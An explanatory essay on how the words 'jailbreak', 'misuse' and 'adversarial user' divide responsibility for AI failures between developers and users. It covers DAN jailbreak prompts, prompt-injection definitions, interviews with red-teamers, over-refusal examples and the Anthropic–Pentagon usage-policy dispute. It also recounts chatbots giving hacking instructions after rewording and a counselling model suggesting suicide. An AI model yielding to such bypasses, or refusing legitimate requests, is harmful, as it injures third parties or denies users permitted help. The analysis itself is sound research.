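# How the Words "Jailbreak" and "Misuse" Assign Responsibility Between AI Developers and Users

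## What do "jailbreak", "misuse" and "adversarial user" mean, and where did they come from?

In AI, a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past the limits its developer has set. People began to use the word for chatbots in the winter of 2022–23, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is one of several terms for what happens when an AI system produces something its developer meant to prevent. Another is misuse, which means using a system in a way that breaks some standard of proper use. An adversarial user is someone whom others treat as an opponent trying to make the system fail. Security researchers also speak of attacks and vulnerabilities, and lawyers of defects. All of these words were used elsewhere before anyone applied them to chatbots, and each implies that a different party acted.

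These limits are called safeguards, a term for any measure meant to stop a system from giving harmful help. Developers train models to decline certain requests, usually by rating sample answers and adjusting the model towards the ones that score well. They run filters, separate programs that check and sometimes block what the user types or the model writes. They also monitor accounts, suspend people who break the rules and restrict who may use a model. A request that gets past one safeguard can still be stopped by another. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

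Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his former partner's email account. The chatbot declines, as its developer trained it to. He rewords the question a few times until it gives him instructions that work, and he uses them to read her mail. Most people would describe the chatbot's part in this with a more loaded term than the neutral "safeguard failure", which means only that the system produced what its safeguards were meant to prevent, whatever the cause.

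| Word | The event in a sentence | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | He jailbroke the chatbot. | The user, by getting past a restriction |
| Misuse | He misused the chatbot. | The user, by breaking a standard of proper use |
| Attack | He attacked the model. | The user, as an opponent of the developer |
| Vulnerability | The model had a vulnerability and he found it. | The user, but the weakness was there before him |
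| Defect | The developer released a defective product. | The developer |

All five sentences fit the same facts. The man is the subject of the sentences that use "jailbreak", "misuse" and "attack". He shares the sentence with the product when the word is "vulnerability", a security term for a weakness in a product that someone can exploit. The sentence that uses "defect" leaves him out, since he is merely the customer who happened to come across the fault.

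"Jailbreak" describes how a person got the answer, while "misuse" describes what the person did with the system, judged by somebody's standard. If the man in the story had asked once, plainly, and received the same instructions, the harm to his former partner would have been identical. He would still have misused the chatbot, but hardly anyone would say that he had jailbroken it. If a woman wanted to get into her late father's account to settle his bills, and reworded her question after a refusal, she would have jailbroken the chatbot just as he did, but it is doubtful whether she would have misused it.

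### Four kinds of responsibility

Calling someone responsible for the stolen mail can mean at least four things. One is that the person caused the harm. The man did so by breaking into the account, and the developer's model contributed if he could not have broken in without the instructions. Finding one cause does not rule out others.

It can also mean that someone deserves blame, which depends on what each party knew, intended and could have done differently. Most of the blame here falls on the man, but some falls on the developer if it knew that simple rewording defeated the refusal and did not try to fix this.

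Liability, the legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm, is a separate matter. In many legal systems, the maker of a defective product can owe an injured person money even if it was not careless.

Last, somebody has to be given the task of preventing a repeat. The man can stop, but he cannot change the model for the next person who asks. The developer can change it, and a deployer (an organisation that offers or uses an AI system in its own product or service) can provide limited protection by adding its own filters.

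The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly divided responsibility into role, cause, liability and capacity in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). This matters for jailbreaks because people easily mistake a good answer about one sense of responsibility for an answer about another. For example, "the user tricked the model" is a reasonable thing to say about blame, but it doesn't settle who should repair the model.

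### "Jailbreak": from an owner's freedom to an attack

The "jail" in "jailbreak" comes from Unix, the family of operating systems to which the iPhone's software belongs. Unix has a function named chroot that confines a user to one folder and hides the rest of the disk, and administrators called the confined space a chroot jail. According to an O'Reilly manual of iPhone hacks, "jail" came to cover any arrangement that restricts access to certain directories and limits which programs can run. Apple shipped the iPhone with both kinds of restriction, and jailbreaking removed them. One stopped the owner from writing to the part of the storage that held the operating system, and the other stopped the phone from running programs from the part that held the owner's data.

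Hackers began working on the iPhone almost as soon as it went on sale in the summer of 2007. Mah's *Hackers gain shell access to iPhone* (2007) reported on 7 July that a group had obtained command-line access. By September, the opening lines of *A root shell in my pocket (and maybe yours)* (2007), from the security company Rapid7, mentioned jailbreaking as one of the chores of setting up a new phone. Apple then issued an update that removed nearly every unauthorised program, and about two dozen programmers worked to restore them. In October, Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) described their success as a "jailbreak" and the contest with Apple as cat-and-mouse.

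The programmers had got in through a flaw in the phone's web browser that had first been reported more than a year and a half earlier and that other platforms had long since fixed. Fortune expected Apple to fix it on the iPhone within weeks. So owners' freedom depended from the beginning on a security flaw that strangers might also exploit. The O'Reilly manual dealt with this by separating the "benevolent" hacking it taught, which people did to their own phones, from the "malicious breed" of hacker who took over other people's.

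Ownership was also central when the US government considered jailbreaking. American copyright law forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including a phone's built-in software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested one for jailbreaking. Apple objected, arguing that its approval system protected consumers as well as the company, that buyers only licensed the software, and that a modified operating system was an infringing copy.

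The government's decision, published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010), rested on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without its owner's consent. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, relied on fair use because she could not determine whether buyers owned their copy of the software. Owners who jailbreak add functions to their own devices, privately and without commercial gain, and the Register judged such a use "innocuous at worst and beneficial at best". A typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of code out of more than 8 million. Apple feared that jailbreaking would harm its reputation and the integrity of the iPhone's "ecosystem", but the Register answered that these were the interests of a company that makes and sells a device, which copyright law did not exist to protect.

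The exemption was narrower than its reputation suggests. It covered circumvention done solely to run lawfully obtained applications, and it lifted only the copyright prohibition. EFF warned owners that Apple could still hinder their "freedom of choice" by technical and contractual means. Even so, by 2010 the word "jailbreak" had come to imply a device owner and a manufacturer that wanted to keep controlling the device after the sale.

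OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within days, users were sharing screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of ways to get around its refusals, which they called "jailbreaks", a word borrowed from phone owners. The best-known prompts gave the chatbot an alter ego named DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Newsio's *ChatGPT's jailbreak tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) dates the earliest version to December 2022. As OpenAI blocked successive versions, users wrote numbered replacements, reaching DAN 6.0 by 7 February 2023.

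Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* said that users were trying to jailbreak the chatbot "like you would an iPhone". The language of freedom also carried over from phone jailbreaking. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose political bias in ChatGPT, help programmers by showing them its failures, and remind everyone that there is always a way around "freedom restricting rules".

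In an interview for *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, placed the hobby of jailbreaking in a tradition that goes back at least to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who hacked telephone systems. Their most famous trick was to reproduce the tones that controlled the network, which let them make free calls. Burrell found most of the jailbreaking she saw playful, but added that people could use the same methods in less playful ways.

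Her comparison to phone phreaking fits chatbots better than the iPhone comparison does in one respect. A phone phreak manipulated a network that belonged to the telephone company, and someone who prompts ChatGPT likewise sends signals to machines that belong to somebody else. The ChatGPT user has no device of their own to free and does not alter the model. Most of the Register's reasons for calling a jailbreak innocuous therefore don't apply to chatbots.

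OpenAI treated the jailbreakers of 2023 as both helpers and rule-breakers. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. The spokesperson also said it would warn, suspend or ban a user who kept prompting for content against its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reposted a jailbreaker's work and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released models. Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its opponent, a practice that comes from military exercises.

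Over the following year, the security vocabulary prevailed. In January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines on attacks against AI systems, and SecurityWeek quoted a researcher who praised them for including real-world examples such as the DAN jailbreak. That March the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which hostile text gets into an application built on a model. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which call each a "class of attacks" and define jailbreaking as attacks meant to subvert the safety filters in the model itself.

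Some of that shift follows from the facts. An unapproved application on a phone mattered mainly to the owner and to Apple, whereas working instructions for a weapon matter to people who never touched the chatbot. "Attack" can be the right word when somebody could be hurt. But Willison's definition depends on what the prompt does to the filters, not on its purpose. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to get a forecast of the national college basketball tournament after ChatGPT refused to give one, and that counts as an attack under Willison's definition.

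### "Adversarial": from an input to a person

In the research that led to today's models, "adversarial" first described pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., December 2013), which NIST (2025) lists among the references of its current taxonomy of attacks, showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a program misidentify photographs it had previously identified correctly. In one well-known set, the program identified every altered picture as an ostrich. The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples and used calculations to search for the smallest change that would make the program give a chosen wrong answer. They meant no harm, and used "adversarial" to describe the effect of an input on a model.

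Computer security already had its own use of "adversary", for the imagined opponent against whom engineers test a design. With chatbots, the two usages merged. A passage that Willison (2023) posted on his blog on 5 March 2023 shows an intermediate use. It describes "adversarial training", in which one chatbot "plays the adversary" and attacks another, so that OpenAI can add the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data and the model can learn to ignore them. The adversary here is a program, but it stands in for users, because its purpose is to stop them from tricking ChatGPT into bad behaviour. Two years later, NIST announced the new edition of its taxonomy with a sentence in which the adversaries do the attacking themselves: "Adversaries can attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make them malfunction."

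Engineers have good reason to plan for adversarial users, since some users do try hard to defeat safeguards and testing that relied only on cooperative users would find very little. The term becomes a problem when people use it to describe a particular person. An adversarial input makes the model fail no matter who sends it, and a tester on the developer's payroll, a bored student and a thief can all type the same sentence. Calling the sender an adversarial user adds a claim about motive, and the text itself may contain no evidence for that claim.

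### "Misuse": from a forecast to a kind of attack

The term "misuse" entered AI policy before most of the public had access to powerful AI tools. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast of how criminals, governments and others might use AI to threaten digital, physical and political security. The report defined malicious use by intent, including practices meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It treated users as the wrongdoers but assigned much of the preventive work to the AI field. One of its main recommendations was that researchers and engineers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.

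A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style, but published only a small version out of concern about malicious applications. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Four years later, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentioned OpenAI's initial refusal to release the full model while discussing how little effort it took to make ChatGPT produce bigotry.

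GPT-2 had no trained refusals, so a spammer who used it could not have been called a jailbreaker. Misuse at that time meant using a working tool for a bad purpose, and OpenAI's main safeguard was to withhold the model. Responsibility was therefore clearly divided between bad actors, who would deserve the blame for whatever they did, and OpenAI, which had taken on the task of prevention.

Once developers had trained models to refuse some requests, misuse often involved bypassing those refusals, and security writers began to classify it as a type of attack. Cisco's summary of the current NIST taxonomy lists "misuse violations" as one of an attacker's possible objectives, in which an adversary gets past a model's defences to produce harmful content. In that entry, the user is an adversary, the method is what others call a jailbreak, and the result is misuse.

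Other classifications make the event harder to categorize. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the report as separating malicious use, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, from malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. (The remaining category, systemic risk, concerns broad effects on society.) The man who wanted his former partner's mail meets the test for malicious use, and the chatbot that gave him instructions against its training meets the test for a malfunction. Because the first category depends on the user's intent and the second on the system's performance, a single conversation can belong to both, and an analyst who files it under only one omits part of what happened. People also disagree about whose standard defines misuse and whether it requires intent.

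### What the people who do it call it

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023, while the vocabulary was still settling. All of them were deliberately getting language models to produce output the models were not supposed to produce. The researchers first approached those most active in online discussion, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, security testers, students, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers recorded 1,603 minutes of video, sorted the remarks by theme and built a description of the activity from those themes, a method sociologists call grounded theory.

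Participants had no agreed name for the activity. When asked what they would call it, six said prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking and only two jailbreaking. At least eighteen other terms came up, including alchemy, spellcasting and fairness evaluation. One participant described a game of trying to "jailbreak, as they say", which sounds as if they were borrowing someone else's word.

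The interviewees' most common metaphor for the model was a fortress, with walls to get around, a guard to bypass and back doors to find. The next most common was an object that one can push about or back into a corner. They described the model as a captive or a servant less often. The fortress metaphor puts the speaker outside, trying to get in past the defenders, whereas "jailbreak" suggests that the speaker is helping someone inside get out. Judging by these interviews, people who prompted models this way already pictured something close to an attack, even though many of them were doing it for fun.

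Their reasons were mostly curiosity, amusement and concern. Several wanted to show that the safeguards were weak before anyone relied on them. One did not want the public, or the head of OpenAI, to believe that the company had its models under control when a clever opponent could break them down immediately. Inie and colleagues called the activity "LLM red teaming" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT) and described it as limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual work that people do as a loose team. They still call the prompts attacks, so in their usage the word by itself does not imply malice or wrongdoing.

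The sample limits what one can conclude from this, because it consists of people who posted their results openly and agreed to talk. The researchers concede that participants were unlikely to tell them about illegal acts. The study could not include anyone who quietly used the same prompts for fraud, so it cannot show that jailbreakers in general mean well. The researchers approached twelve women and other non-male practitioners, and four took part. One interviewee also joined the team and helped analyse the transcripts, which added expertise but let a practitioner help name the practice. The interviews do establish that "adversarial user" was a poor description of this group. None of the participants claimed to use models only adversarially, and the researchers often found no clear line between intended and adversarial use.

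The study sorted the harms participants raised by whether the user meant to get harmful content and who was affected, which is more useful than adding another label. A user may ask for a drug recipe for himself or for help with phone scams against strangers, or he may have no harmful purpose and be harmed anyway. One participant, who was testing a counselling model, described some ordinary problems, and the model suggested suicide. He was not trying to bypass safeguards, so no term that assumes an adversary describes him. Another participant thought that a rude answer in a private chat mattered little, because only the person who had worked to get it would see it, and that the problem began when the output reached other people.

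### Is there a true model locked inside?

An early complaint about the word "jailbreak" concerned how it describes the model, not who is to blame. On 10 March 2023, a writer using the pseudonym Templarrr published a post titled *Stop calling it "jailbreaking" ChatGPT*, which appears in the archive of the discussion site GreaterWrong. Templarrr argued that using the word means assuming that a real ChatGPT sits behind the polite one and that the right prompt lets it out. But a language model has learned from a huge range of text, from kind to hateful and from careful to reckless, and can write in any of those manners. Training makes the manner of a careful assistant by far the most likely to appear. A prompt that gets past the safeguards produces a different manner, which is no more genuine than the assistant's.

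Reports from early 2023 are only anecdotes, but they give little support to the locked-in picture, which implies that a jailbreak would open up the whole model at once and give access to a hidden, better-informed self. When Vice's reporters tried a DAN prompt after one of OpenAI's updates, ChatGPT took on the role but still refused their requests, "even as DAN", so a prompt can change the character without removing the limits. Riedl's basketball forecast, obtained with a jailbreak, named Gonzaga University as the winner, and Gonzaga did not win. However, Alex Albert, a student who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, thought ChatGPT imitated Hemingway better when jailbroken. What is known about how language models work also supports Templarrr's view.

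The complaint is weaker against "jailbreak" in its computing sense, which doesn't imply a prisoner with a true character. A chroot jail restricts what a program can reach, and breaking it removes the restriction. Language models are similar in that developers add most safeguards after a model has already learned to produce the forbidden material. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that safety measures added afterward are inherently limited and that content from the training data tends to leak out. But "restriction" suggests a barrier outside the model, while a trained refusal is a tendency within it. One of Inie and colleagues' participants changed his mind about this mid-sentence, first describing an ethics layer that the developers had put on top of the model, then one that they had "baked into it".

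How people picture a jailbreak affects what they expect of the developer. Those who imagine a wall will ask for a higher one, while those who think of the assistant as one of the model's many tendencies will ask how reliable the developer could justifiably claim it was. People were already arguing about the developer's responsibility in early discussions of ChatGPT's failures. In a thread titled *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter*, one commenter held that a model which gives out bomb instructions after its maker has trained it not to is misaligned with the maker, meaning that it does not behave as the maker intended. Another replied that the model was only a tool, and asked how OpenAI could be at fault when there was a human pilot "trying to crash the plane". The comparison is fair as far as blame goes, but it does not help with prevention, since only OpenAI could retrain the model,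 and until it did, the model would be just as vulnerable to the next user.

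## Who decides what counts as misuse?

The man who read his former partner's email is an easy case because he meant harm and probably broke both the law and the chatbot's terms of use. But people also break terms of use without meaning harm, and do harm in ways the terms allow. In such cases, whether they have misused the system depends on which standard is used and who set it.

### Four standards

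*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems that can match highly skilled people at most mental work. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to take actions that cause harm, "against the intent of the developer". Under this definition, a customer who used a system to flood an election with lies would not be misusing it if the company had built it for that purpose. This exception hardly matters in a plan that a developer writes for its own products, but it would matter in a court case where the developer's intentions were in dispute.

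*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence and leaves out the developer. Governments can be misusers under this definition, and the paper's examples include repressive surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anderljung and Hazell concede that people disagree about what is harmful, which makes misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept". They therefore limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn. That is sensible in a policy paper, but it leaves the disputed cases unresolved.

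The European Union's AI Act defines misuse by reference to a product's stated purpose. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider (roughly, the developer that puts it on the market) has specified in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose but may result from human behaviour the provider could have expected. The definition doesn't require intent to harm, so a teacher who uses an essay-marking program to guess which pupils are depressed has misused it even if the teacher wants to help them.

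The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. Calling something foreseeable misuse under the Act therefore gives the provider a duty, whereas calling something misuse under Shah and colleagues' definition identifies an opponent. Because sales material helps define a system's purpose under the Act, a company cannot easily use its terms to disown a use that its advertisements promoted. A chatbot sold as a helper with almost anything has few uses outside its purpose, which means that much of the harm it does would not count as misuse.

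Under the remaining standard, misuse is whatever the usage policy forbids. Customers accept this policy by contract when they sign up, but the developer writes it and can change it or make exceptions. A ban doesn't necessarily mean the user is doing anything immoral. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prohibits certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", a phrase quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

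A ban in a usage policy can also help define a product's intended purpose under European law. CEE Legal Matters gives the hypothetical example of Microsoft forbidding customers to use Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications. Because of the ban, a company that screened CVs with it anyway would be changing the system's purpose, and if the new use was high-risk, the company would take over the provider's legal duties from Microsoft. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, thought such provisions could be a "massive time bomb" for businesses that did not realise they had become providers.

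### Five cases

Five cases show how much the standards differ. A fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter about changed bank details, gets it because the request looks ordinary, and sends it to another firm's customers. A teenager in distress asks about ways to hurt himself. A researcher bypasses the safeguards to get a forbidden answer, reports it to the developer and does nothing else with it. A curious user asks about home remedies and receives advice that would poison her. A government wants to use a system for a lawful purpose that the developer's terms forbid.

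| Is it misuse? | Shah and colleagues: intended harm, against the developer's intent | Anderljung and Hazell: intended harm | EU AI Act: outside the stated purpose, but foreseeable | Usage policy: forbidden by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who needs no bypass | Yes | Yes | Yes; fraud is outside the purpose and easy to foresee | Yes, if the policy bans fraud |
| Distressed teenager | Doubtful; he is nobody's adversary | Doubtful; it depends on what he means to do | Yes, unless the provider promoted the system for emotional support | Yes, if the policy bans the topic or users of his age |
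| Researcher testing safeguards | No | No | Probably; testing is not the purpose, but it is foreseeable | Yes, unless the developer permits testing |
| Curious user who gets harmful advice | No | No | Only if the purpose excludes health advice | Only if the policy bans health questions |
| Government that wants a lawful but forbidden use | Disputed; the parties disagree about harm | Disputed, for the same reason | The Act exempts purely military and national security systems | Yes, if the government accepted the terms |

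The standards agree only about the fraudster. The teenager may have misused the chatbot under both the contract and the Act, but the two assign responsibility differently. If he broke the contract, the developer can say that he should not have been using the chatbot. OpenAI has cited its terms in response to the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Under the Act, if the teenager's conversation was foreseeable misuse, the provider should have expected and prepared for users like him.

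Whether a researcher violates a contract depends on the developer's permission. If the developer has invited testing, the same prompts, sent for the same reasons, count as a service instead of a violation.

Neither definition based on intent applies to the curious user, so an analyst has to look elsewhere for the fault. Shah and colleagues would place it in the system. They would call the advice a mistake if the system did not know that it would hurt her, and misalignment if the system did know, in a broad sense of knowing that they spell out. Misalignment is their term for a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend.

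Whoever sets the standard for misuse also determines which innocent people get refused, because a developer often cannot see why someone is asking. In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the court order, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Most people who are mistakenly refused have no such help. Anderljung and Hazell report that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, would not draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". They call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction meant to prevent misuse may prevent more legitimate use instead.

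### When the customer is a government

One way to take the decision away from developers is to let the law define misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phone apps, extracts 144 tasks from six laws and regulations on the improper use of apps and from violations that authorities and news media had made public. It pairs each task with the legal reason for treating it as misuse. An advantage of this approach is that developers cannot rewrite laws to suit themselves, as they can usage policies. But laws differ between countries, and legislators may not have foreseen what a new system can do.

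The US military demanded this standard in its dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under a looser policy than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with the model. A forbidden use would have been misuse under the contract even without a jailbreak.

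In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a court ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave him three days to agree.

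Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. That designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

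Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. If we take him at his word, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who was entitled to decide.

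The Pentagon had a good argument on that question. Elected governments are accountable to the public for military decisions in a way that contractors are not, and Amodei himself accepted that such decisions belonged to the Department. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

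Anthropic gave two reasons for its bans, and they deserve different weight. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A manufacturer is well placed to warn about the limits of its product, though the buyer may still choose to take the risk. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". That may be true, but a company has less obvious authority to fill a gap in the law than to describe its own product.

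Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes, with opposite results. In August 2026, the California court set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would agree.

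Neither ruling settled whether the forbidden uses would have been misuse. But the Washington judges disagreed over whether a finding against the developer requires bad intent, as the definitions of misuse require of the user. The statute covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, and that a contractor who openly enforced its terms was guilty of neither.

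The dispute also exposes a weakness in usage policies as a general standard, because their force depends on who the customer is. The Pentagon could ask for different terms or go to another developer, while a teenager has to accept the standard terms or do without the chatbot. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

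### Harm that no single actor caused

All of these standards judge how somebody used a system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this leaves out too much. At the time, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where people use it unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies such as punishing the culprit or making the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which considers the incentives and surroundings that shaped the decisions. In this view, a risk has a structural cause when changing the behaviour of a single person or organisation would leave it much the same.

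Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent view, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to cause a war that many of them regarded as defensive. The trains worked, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that such a cause is possible.

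In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Calling the crash an accident leaves out their deliberate decision, but calling it misuse implies that the person operating the car did something wrong.

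The same reasoning can apply to a jailbreak. Suppose a developer releases a model before its safeguards are ready because a rival is about to release one, and a user then bypasses the safeguards and harms somebody. The user did misuse the model, but describing the harm only as misuse leaves out the early release and the competition that prompted it.

Structure can also become an excuse, if pressure on every company is taken to mean that none of them chose anything. Particular engineers at Uber switched off the brake, and their managers could have told them to switch it back on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structure to the other two categories without using it to excuse anyone. The domestic remedies they suggest include regulation and clear rules on legal liability, which would give particular companies a reason to resist the pressure.

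Dafoe is also one of Shah's co-authors at Google DeepMind, and their plan keeps structural risk as a category, with nearly the same test. The plan then sets structural risk aside because a developer can do little about it without new norms or institutions. It also sets aside mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely. That leaves misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI is. This may be a reasonable way to divide up research on catastrophes, but it would be a misleading guide to everyday failures because it would exclude the curious user with the poisonous remedy.

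### How much recorded misuse involved a bypass?

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, sorted the cases by whether someone had exploited a system's ordinary capabilities or attacked the system itself. Nearly nine in ten involved ordinary capabilities. The most common kind of misuse was imitating real or invented people. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of his colleagues.

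Hardly any of the attacks came from criminals. The study recorded four cases of jailbreaking and eleven of prompt injection, a related technique, all for research. It found only two compromises outside research and testing. One was a tool that lets artists make their pictures bad training data for companies that copy them without permission, and the other was a chatbot that offered uncensored answers.

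The study defines misuse as deliberate use that may cause harm, as well as any attack on an AI system, whatever the attacker wants. Its dataset therefore includes both researchers who demonstrated a weakness so that someone could fix it and people who sold fake nude pictures. The study also counts uses that may have broken no rule. For instance, two activist groups recreated the voices of people who had died in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns.

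The nine-in-ten figure comes from press reports about the tools of 2023 and early 2024. Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may often go unreported. Reporters also seldom explain whether the maker of a fake video had to reword a refused request, so some cases counted as use of ordinary capabilities may have involved a bypass. But the gap between the two groups is too wide for moderate errors to close.

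*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) provides a newer count, classifying 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 that involved AI systems in actual use. The most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias, whereas academic research, according to the paper, often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. The paper sorts incidents by type of threat, so its results cannot directly update the nine-in-ten figure. It also defines misuse much more broadly than the other sources, including "unintended" uses as well as malicious ones. Its examples range from jailbreaking to "shadow AI", which usually means employees using AI tools that their employer has not approved. Two counts of misuse may therefore differ because the incidents changed or because the counts define misuse differently.

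If most misuse in the early record involved no bypass, stronger refusals would have prevented only a small part of it. A fraudster's polite letter is harmless until he sends it, and a model that refused to write such letters would be of little use to honest businesses. Marchal and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce some abuses, such as sexual images of people who have not consented, by cleaning training data and restricting prompts. They also recommend public measures against deceptive portrayals, including warnings that teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. In such cases developers have a fair point when they say they cannot prevent misuse alone.

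### Why keep the category?

Despite its many definitions, the word "misuse" is worth keeping for a practical reason, which is that it can group problems that need similar defences. Shah and colleagues chose their categories on this basis. For misuse, they recommend giving the people who test safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers. They also propose limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and monitoring for suspicious requests. None of these measures would help the woman who asked about home remedies. She needs a model with better knowledge of poisons, and perhaps a separate check on its answers.

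Motive also matters within misuse. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 43 specialists in protecting people from online abuse, whose fields were child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The specialists thought AI could help them investigate abuse and detect it at scale, but some other defences they envisioned suit certain abusers better than others. For example, persuasive counter-messages might reach someone whom extremists are trying to recruit but are unlikely to discourage a thief.

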